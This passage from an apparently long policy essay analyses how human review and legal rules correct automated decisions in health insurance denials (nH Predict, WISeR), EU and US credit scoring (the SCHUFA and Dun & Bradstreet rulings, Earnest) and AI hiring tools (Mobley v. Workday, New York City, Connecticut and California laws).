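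In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they would need (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must produce documents on the goals behind nH Predict, including whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgment, as well as records on how the company evaluated and paid coordinators and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company does not have to disclose the source code or data. An individual appeal would not have brought out this kind of information about the system.

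Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to request class action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's fall. Another plaintiff, William Hull, has since died, and the plaintiffs asked the court in July to let his executors take his place (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026).

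The parties are also arguing about damages. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) explains that one measure is how much customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review by clinicians. This measure would make it easier to compensate a large group, because nobody would have to prove that a particular denial was wrong, but it has little to do with what the worst-affected families lost. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit, and a federal court in Kentucky dismissed only part of it in the *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025).

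### How many wrong denials do appeals correct?

Potter cites figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, for Medicare Advantage in 2023. Insurers decided nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

For every 1,000 denials, there are 120 appeals, of which 96 succeed, assuming an 80% success rate. Nobody contests the other 880 denials. Across all 3.2 million denials, no reviewer looked again at about 2.8 million.

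Every Medicare Advantage member can appeal a denial, so coverage in the formula for requested review is essentially 100%. If uptake is also 12% among people with wrong denials, appeals correct at most 12% of those denials. But these people are probably more likely to appeal, so their uptake could be much higher.

The 80% figure covers only appealed denials, which are not a random sample, so it does not show that four in five of all denials are wrong. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they think they have a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends records the insurer had not seen, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the information available. An insurer may also give in to avoid the cost of a dispute.

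The result depends heavily on how many of the 880 uncontested denials were wrong. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that, of the appealed denials, only the 96 overturned were wrong.

| Share of uncontested denials that were wrong (assumed) | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 12% |
| 20% | 272 | 35% |
| 5% | 140 | 69% |

The same appeal statistics could therefore come from a review right that misses nearly all wrong denials or from one that works fairly well. Finding out which requires examining denials that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general came close to this in a 2022 audit by sampling Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019, whether or not they had been appealed. The inspector general found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that share also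 held in 2023, about 130 of every 1,000 denials were wrong, and appeals could have corrected up to 74% of them. The actual figure is probably below 74%, since some of the 96 successful appeals would have depended on new records.

Unappealed denials are not always better justified than appealed ones, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed. Nursing home patients may also leave bad denials unchallenged, because those who most need more care can be the least able to appeal.

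The Lokken plaintiffs allege a reversal rate of over 90%, which many people online have turned into a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. Potter explains that the figure covers only the denials that patients challenged. The plaintiffs also allege that about 0.2% of patients appeal, which matches a figure PBS reports from federal data for 2021, when insurers issued more than 49 million denials. Those data come from plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace and mostly concern bills for care patients had already received. The 12% figure is a better guide to prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage, though neither figure isolates appeals against nH Predict.

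### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer may use AI in its reviews, but the tool may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. The insurer must review the tool's performance periodically, and state regulators can inspect the tool.

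SB 1120 is a much better rule than one that requires only a signature, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds cannot have considered 50 medical histories. But an older part of the same California statute, which the Cigna plaintiffs rely on, already reserved these denials for licensed physicians, and Cigna ran PxDx for years while that rule was in force. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's decisions would find it difficult to comply with that state's law too, but it said so only after a reporter had described the system. The new power to inspect will help only if regulators use it without waiting for journalists to find the problem.

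Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. Maryland and Nebraska also restrict denials by AI alone.

None of these laws covers everyone, because federal law largely exempts Medicare Advantage plans and employers that fund their own plans from state insurance rules. SB 1120 would not have protected the patients in the Lokken case, who had Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules do require a physician or another suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial made on medical grounds, and UnitedHealth says its medical directors do this.

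Traditional, government-run Medicare has seldom used prior authorisation. Potter puts the number of reviews at fewer than 400,000 in 2023. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began to expand prior authorisation for selected services, including skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators, in six states. Private vendors screen the requests with AI, and a licensed clinician must make any denial. The vendors earn a share of the spending they prevent, although Medicare can audit them and adjust their pay for quality.

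WISeR therefore gives the vendor that employs the reviewer a financial reason to prefer denials. Medicare could offset this by having independent doctors check a random sample of each vendor's denials, whether or not anyone appealed. It could then charge the vendor more for each wrong denial than the vendor earned from it.

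## Credit decisions in Europe and the United States

In the EU, a lender may not let software alone refuse an applicant unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies. A US lender may do so, but it must give the applicant specific reasons and is liable for discrimination. Lenders in both places use similar software, so credit allows an unusually direct comparison of the two legal approaches.

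### How a score became a decision

German lenders often rely on a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on how people pay their bills. The largest bureau, SCHUFA, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

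This left OQ with nobody who would explain the decision, because the lender that made it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA denied having decided anything. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision. The court went through the three conditions in Article 22(1):

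1. **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The court found this broad enough to cover a calculation of how likely someone is to repay.
2. **It is solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to predict a person's behaviour.
3. **It affects the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. The score therefore had a serious effect on OQ even though another company sent the refusal.

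The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, so it matters how often the outcome follows the score. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court instead looked for evidence of what employees had done with each driver's file. A bank employee could open every file, and the score would still count as a solely automated decision if low scores nearly always led to refusals. This makes it much harder for a bureau to avoid Article 22 by citing review by the lender's staff.

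The CJEU also confirmed the Working Party's view that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, so SCHUFA needed an exception. Germany's scoring law regulated only the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could authorise SCHUFA to produce them. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must at least guarantee human intervention and a chance to contest the result. It must also require the operator to use suitable statistical methods and minimise errors. National legislators therefore have less freedom over the safeguards than the text of Article 22 suggests.

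The word "strongly" is the weak point, because a refused applicant cannot see how much weight the lender gave the score, and the lender can say it was one factor among several. The vzbv has proposed a legal presumption that scores are decisive for any company that uses them. It also wants companies that refuse someone because of a score to disclose the score, who calculated it and what part it played.

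Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) argued in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that the judgment's reasoning also covers software that sorts job applications or selects patients for a medical study. On this reading, whoever makes the final decision would need enough expertise and time to question the software's proposal. Few loan officers could do that with a score whose factors and weights the credit bureau keeps secret.

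### What the bureau has to explain

A case from Vienna established what a credit bureau has to tell people like OQ. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It then disclosed nothing further. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough, so CK had to sue again to have the ruling enforced.

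The score the bureau disclosed to CK also contradicted what had happened, because it showed very good credit standing. An expert appointed by the second court thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, and the complexity of the bureau's system did not excuse it from explaining. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had arrived at the assessment that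 the phone company used, if that assessment did differ from the score it sent CK.

This kind of explanation would help Anna a great deal. If the bank told her that it would have approved her without the unpaid debt, she would see the mistake at once, whereas a formula would probably mean nothing to her. It is less useful when the model itself is bad. If the software penalised people who had recently moved house, Anna could learn that a longer stay at her address would have got her the loan, but not whether moving house really makes people less likely to repay.

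The CJEU ruled that an operator claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also found that an Austrian law generally denying people access where it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. Operators can therefore no longer refuse access just by declaring their method secret. But the ruling came more than five years after CK's first court victory, and very few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

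### The Hamburg fine

Regulators can enforce the duty to explain even if the applicant does not sue. In September 2025 Hamburg's commissioner announced a €492,000 fine on an unnamed financial company. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit. When they asked why, the company did not give them adequate information. It accepted the fine, which the regulator had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve how it handles such requests.

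The case is unusual because the regulator said publicly that the people refused had good credit. But it fined the company for failing to explain the refusals afterwards, a failure that also led to Uber's daily penalties. The regulator reduced the fine because the company had improved its handling of customers' rights, but did not report that anyone received a card or that the company changed the software.

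### New German rules and a new score

The SCHUFA judgment prompted Germany to replace its scoring law. On 17 April 2026 parliament passed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act as part of the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. The new section took effect on 20 November 2026. *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a government answer to questions from members of parliament, describes detailed rules on which kinds of data may go into a score and what people must be told.

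Limits on data change the score for everyone, including people who never complain. The old law allowed bureaus to use addresses only alongside other data. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected that a February draft of section 37a banned address and bank account data without exception, which it said would endanger established fraud prevention methods. vzbv's *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern* explains that a 2024 draft also gave people the right to contest a score and have a person decide.

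The directive itself goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because its Article 18 lets a borrower ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee also took part. iff (2026), a Hamburg institute that studies financial services, thinks the stricter duty to check creditworthiness could contribute to more careful lending. The rules have applied for only about two weeks, so there is no evidence yet of their effects.

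In March 2026 SCHUFA also changed its practice, introducing a score that people can calculate for themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). It awards points on twelve criteria, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026). This is a big improvement on the broad outline that OQ received, because a person can now see which entry loses them points.

However, lenders have been slow to adopt the new score. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA reported that around 25% of the businesses that had used its older industry scores had adopted the new one, and that it expected about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. A refused applicant may therefore recalculate a score that the lender never saw. CK had much the same problem when she received a good score from the bureau that had rated her a bad risk.

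Consumer advice centres collected complaints about SCHUFA's new score between March and May 2026. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but felt that his score of 695 harmed him. Others had lost points after moving house or switching banks to save money. One person asked SCHUFA to review his score and was told that it was correct and could not be changed. The vzbv selected especially striking cases, so these examples do not show how common such problems are. The first man's score does not prove an error either, since the model may not take savings into account.

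The reply to the man who asked for a review is more worrying. A reviewer who repeats the calculation with a fixed points table will get the same total, just as an Australian official would have got the same debt from Ben's averaged income. Review can correct a wrong entry in the data, but a reviewer can help someone the table treats unfairly only if they are free to depart from it.

### The American duty to give reasons

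The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age and national origin. The act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them.

The duty is the same whether software or a loan officer refused the application. Applicants do not have to show that a decision was "solely" automated, so they avoid the dispute that took years in the Uber and SCHUFA cases. If the refusal relied on a credit report, another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the credit bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then dispute a wrong entry, and the bureau has to investigate.

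Complex models make it harder to state the reasons for a refusal, because a model that combines hundreds of variables may not produce an obvious main one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons like any other lender, and may not use a model if they cannot give them. In a later circular, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form when the form did not list the real one.

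The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The circular on sample forms was among the 67 documents it withdrew that day (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But a lender with an opaque model now has less reason to expect the CFPB to act against it.

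### Earnest's wrong reasons and unrecorded overrides

State authorities can also enforce these duties. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the state's allegations. Earnest denied them and did not admit breaking the law.

According to the state, Earnest gave some applicants the wrong reasons for refusing them a loan. Employees who turned down an application had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu, which sometimes left out factors that Earnest's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When this failed, an employee had to work out why the software had refused the application without knowing how it had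 reached that decision.

Giving a credit applicant the wrong reason for a decision can be worse than giving none. An applicant who is told that her income is too low may spend a year trying to raise it when the software had marked her down for her college.

Human judgment was also part of the problem. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters, the employees who assess loan applications, could override the model on both approval and price. Written policy required a senior officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but this did not happen in practice, and Earnest had no procedure for recording the overrides. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. The state alleged that Earnest then designed a later model partly to replicate these decisions, which would have built the underwriters' unrecorded preferences into the software.

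The state also objected to two automatic criteria. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a school's former students default. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points for it. Another rule rejected anyone without citizenship or a green card, before Earnest had looked at their ability to repay.

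The settlement requires Earnest to:

- test its models and automatic refusal rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of each model, with its training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
- document lending decisions by software and staff, and keep the records for four years;
- use models it can interpret, and have a way to check the accuracy of each reason it gives;
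- stop using the cohort default rate, school rank and the green-card rule;
- set up an oversight team to which employees can safely report concerns;
- report to the Attorney General on its compliance, with annual reports for three years after the initial one.

Human review under Article 22(3) could not have produced most of this. Earnest had already dropped the cohort default rate from its refinancing model in 2017 and the green-card rule in 2023, so in those two cases the settlement mainly prevents their return. The annual tests are probably more valuable, because they can reveal problems that nobody has complained about.

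The people Earnest had refused may have gained nothing. The $2.5 million went to the state, which may pass some of it on to consumers but does not have to. The settlement does not require Earnest to reopen old applications.

### Unequal effect after July 2026

The cohort default rate is an example of disparate impact, or discrimination by unequal effect. A lender applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule hits one group harder without a good enough reason. Suppose a lender compares two versions of a model on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants (the figures are invented):

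| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With school default rate | 700 | 560 | 5% |
| Without it | 690 | 640 | 5% |

Under Regulation B's old "effects test", the lender would struggle to defend the first model. Limiting defaults is a legitimate need, but the second model meets it just as well and narrows the gap between the groups from 140 approvals to 50. The problem appears only when someone compares many files. A person reviewing a single refusal would miss it, because the school's default rate in the file is accurate and the software has processed it as intended.

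The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. An executive order of April 2025 had directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in their rules and enforcement. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new text, which states that ECOA does not provide for the test. A neutral criterion now counts as discrimination only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

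Requiring proof of intent suits machine learning poorly, because a model can learn a proxy for race from its training data without anyone at the lender intending it. An applicant would have to show what the people who built or kept the model knew and wanted, and a lender that never tests its model can truthfully say that it did not know. The effects test had given lenders a reason to check their models.

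The CFPB mainly argues that the wording of ECOA does not support claims based on effects. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that regulators and courts had accepted such claims for about 50 years, and that Congress amended the act several times without excluding them. Judges may interpret the act themselves, because since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to annul the rule, but not to suspend it in the meantime.

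Borrowers can still turn to other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, applicants depend mostly on state law. California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes, but Mississippi has no credit discrimination statute.

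Massachusetts would find the federal claim over the cohort default rate in its Earnest case much harder to win today. It could still rely on its own consumer protection act, under which it separately alleged that using this variable was unfair. The American design therefore remains fairly strong in some states, but its federal part now does little to make lenders fix models that discriminate unintentionally.

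### Who finds the error, and who fixes it

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of an error | Applicants who ask for an explanation; regulators that investigate | Refused applicants, if the stated reasons are accurate; regulators that investigate |
| Who can correct it | A reviewer at the operator, or the bureau if its data are wrong | The bureau if its data are wrong; the lender may reconsider but usually need not |
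| Whether the model must change | Rarely because of one complaint; German law now limits the data used in scores | If it breaks anti-discrimination law, which now depends heavily on the state |

The American rule makes it easier for applicants to notice that something has gone wrong. Anna's notice would mention an unpaid debt, and she would know that she had none. In the EU, a lender that refuses someone because of a database search has to say so and name the database, but the applicant usually has to ask how a score was produced. The explanation should then be fuller than the few reasons on an American form.

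EU law gives applicants a better way to correct a credit decision, at least on paper. Anna can require the bank to have a person review her case. In the US, she can have the bureau delete the debt from her file, but she then has to apply again and hope that the bank's software produces a different result. If the data are right but the model's assessment of her is wrong, American law generally gives her no one to appeal to.

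The value of this European advantage is unknown because there appear to be no public figures on how many refused applicants in the EU ask for human review, or how many of them then get credit. Without these figures, uptake and the correction rate for credit can't be calculated. When members of parliament asked how many credit bureau entries were wrong or unlawful, the German government answered in May 2026 that it had no information and referred them to the data protection authorities of the German states.

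Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand the information they need from any lender or bureau, including how many people it refused, how many asked for a review and how many refusals it reversed. To estimate how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, the authorities would also have to check a random sample of them, as the American inspector general did with health insurance denials.

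## Hiring and firing by software in the United States

American employers usually do not have to give reasons for rejecting a job applicant, although lenders must give reasons for refusing a loan application. Most job applicants therefore never learn whether software scored them or which company built it. The leading case on such software, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns whether the vendor is liable for discrimination as well as the employer. The applicants have won several procedural rulings, but no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

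### Why Mobley sued the vendor

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software beginning in 2017 and that every employer rejected him. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) recounts some of these applications. He applied to Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. the same day. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

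Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, but not the employers, all of which used Workday. Any one employer could have had a good reason to reject him, so the pattern appears only when the rejections are considered together.

Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. But the three statutes he relies on, which cover race, age and disability, define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be such an agent if an employer delegates a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the company performs that function with people or with software.

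Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. In that case, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was.

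She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted this result. That left disparate impact, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed from its credit rules in 2026. The theory is safer in employment law. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that the federal employment agency withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, but Congress wrote the test for race and sex discrimination into the statute, so no agency can repeal it.

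### Workday's AI and the employer's settings

Many companies supply software used in hiring without being an employer's agent. Judge Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40. The employer has discriminated, but the spreadsheet's maker has not, because its product took no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part in that decision, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

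In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court applied the same distinction to Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone because its AI cannot reject an applicant without the employer's participation. Judge Lin replied that participating in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, so an applicant with a "low" score could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend.

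On this reasoning, however, Workday is not responsible for a rule that an employer sets itself. If an employer told the software to reject everyone who graduated more than ten years ago, the rule would disproportionately exclude older applicants, but it would be the employer's act even though Workday's software carried it out. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) advises employers to record which AI features they turned on, which criteria they set and why.

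The distinction becomes much harder to apply when software learns from an employer's behaviour. Mobley alleges that one Workday tool can notice that an employer disfavours certain candidates and then recommend fewer people like them. The tool would then be following a rule that neither the employer nor the vendor wrote. Judge Lin deferred to a later stage the question of how much employers' preferences contribute to any unequal effect.

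### What the 15,000 have joined

The 2025 order let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can join if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. The standard of proof at this stage was low, roughly whether the claim was plausible. Judge Lin did not require members to show they would have got the job. For an order to stop the practice, it is enough that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again. Their qualifications could still matter for damages.

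Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined the lawsuit against Workday by November 2026. That number is large for a lawsuit but probably a very small share of those eligible. Workday told the court in 2025 that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. That figure counts applications rather than people, and it includes younger applicants and employers that never turned on the AI. But even if only ten million people were eligible, about 0.15% of them had joined.

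The applicants now also want the court to approve class actions over race, sex, age and disability. People normally belong to a class unless they opt out, so it would matter much less if few people signed up.

In June 2026 Judge Lin found that Workday can be directly liable under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act for what it does on employers' behalf, whether or not those employers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). This helps the plaintiffs because Mobley's earlier California claim had failed partly because he had not identified an employer that discriminated. The judge also found that people outside California can sue under the act, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race discrimination claim and a theory about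 how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the class actions and asked the court to decertify the age collective. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argued that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI scored them. Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

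The comparison is a fair reason to doubt that Workday's AI explains every rejection, but it provides little evidence about age bias because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications at employers that use the AI. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and Workday says this is because the plaintiffs obtained no age data.

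The plaintiffs sought better data, but Strydom reports that the court refused in 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, which sit in password-protected accounts on Workday's servers and belong to the employers. The plaintiffs also cannot get Workday's own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. They could seek the records from the employers, who are not defendants, but the proposed classes involve hundreds of employers. Operator accountability depends on someone being able to measure what the system did, which is difficult without the records or the tests.

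The federal age claim could also fail on appeal, because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive (2026) reports, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). A reversal could therefore come after years of work. The hearing on Workday's November filings is set for 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

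### Is a vendor really an agent?

Chang defends Judge Lin's theory. Congress did not define "agent" in these statutes, so courts should give the word its ordinary common-law meaning. An agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, and both must agree to the arrangement. An employer that buys Workday's service and uploads its vacancies plainly agrees, and the screening serves the employer's purposes.

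Control is the difficult part of showing that Workday is an employer's agent, because the employer cannot inspect the model or supervise it as it works. A critic would say this makes Workday an independent contractor selling a product. Chang replies that the law requires only a right to control, even one the employer seldom uses. Employers can switch features off, change the settings, audit the results, override a score or cancel the contract. A client has much the same control over a lawyer, who is an agent even though the client does not direct the lawyer's professional judgment.

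This is a good legal answer, but it gives Workday an argument, because the powers that make the employer a principal are the same ones Workday cites to show that employers make the decisions.

Workday also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Judge Lin found that the reasoning in *Miller* does not apply to Workday. The appeals court wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and it assumed that an employer facing liability would control its own staff. A customer does not have comparable control over Workday.

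Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability for decades, and that vendors and customers can divide the risk by contract. Chang is responding to the practical objection that liability could cripple the software industry. The vendor should be liable because it can fix a model for thousands of employers at once, but it has less reason to do so if a contract makes its customers cover the cost of any claim.

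For software that only makes recommendations, Chang's test depends on how recruiters use them. The vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override the score, because the score is then in effect the decision, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. This resembles the SCHUFA judgment, in which a credit score counted as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. Under Chang's test, a vendor's liability could vary from one customer to the next, which is why Workday argues that a court would have to examine agency job by job.

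In January 2026, applicants sued Eightfold, whose software ranks candidates for recruiters, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. They argue that Eightfold compiled reports on them without proper disclosure, a claim that does not require them to prove that Eightfold made the hiring decision. If they win, applicants might find out what the software recorded about them, which Mobley has never been able to do.

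### Three laws, and what each requires

States and cities have meanwhile written rules of their own.

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Connecticut, SB 5 | California, SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | July 2023 | October 2026; disclosure from October 2027 | July 2027 |
| Employer's main duty | Annual independent bias audit and notice to candidates | Disclose the software; answer for discrimination it causes | Not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss |
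| Role of a human | None required | None required | Corroborate decisions based primarily on software |
| Who can act | A city agency | Attorney general on disclosure; victims of discrimination under existing law | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Penalty | Up to $500, then $500 to $1,500 | Remedies for unfair trade practices or discrimination | $500 per violation |

New York City counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe as much as $546,500 in fines. But *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state comptroller, in a December 2025 audit, found the city's enforcement "ineffective" over the law's first two years. The city misrouted complaints and reviewed employers' published bias audits only superficially. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's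 recommendations, but until it does, the expected penalty is small. If the chance of being caught were one in 100, for example, an employer that broke the law every day for a year would expect to pay about $5,500, which may well be less than the cost of an audit.

The audit requirement is still sensible because it produces the kind of group comparison that the Workday plaintiffs lack. An audit gives applicants and regulators a starting point for examining a tool, though it does not prove that the tool is fair.

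Connecticut does not require an audit, as Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* notes. Under its law, signed on 27 May 2026, an employer's use of automated technology is no defence to a discrimination complaint. According to LexBlog, the state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers therefore have a reason to test and to act on the results, though testing is not guaranteed to protect them.

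Mills seems generous in calling the clause the strictest employer liability provision in any state. Judge Lin had already observed that employers cannot escape discrimination law by delegating hiring to someone else, so the clause mostly confirms what a careful court would have held anyway. It is still useful because it stops employers from wasting a claimant's time with the argument that delegation shields them.

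The disclosure duty is weaker. From October 2027, employers must tell people when software is a "substantial factor" in a decision about them. Nixon Peabody (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce this duty, and that employers may first get 60 days to fix violations that occur up to the end of 2027. An applicant who never receives the notice cannot sue over its absence and may never learn of any other grounds for a lawsuit.

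### California's human check

SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. The office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it the first such law in the country. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the software's output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

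That gives the reviewer a veto, which many reviewers lack. But the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, instead of using personnel files, interviews or the employee's work.

In a hypothetical case, software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because it recorded 60 packed boxes an hour against a target of 100, but her scanner was faulty and missed many of the boxes. A supervisor who finds the same figure in the scanner log and confirms the recommendation seems to have satisfied the law. The supervisor would learn about the fault by talking to the worker or watching her work, but SB 947 requires neither.

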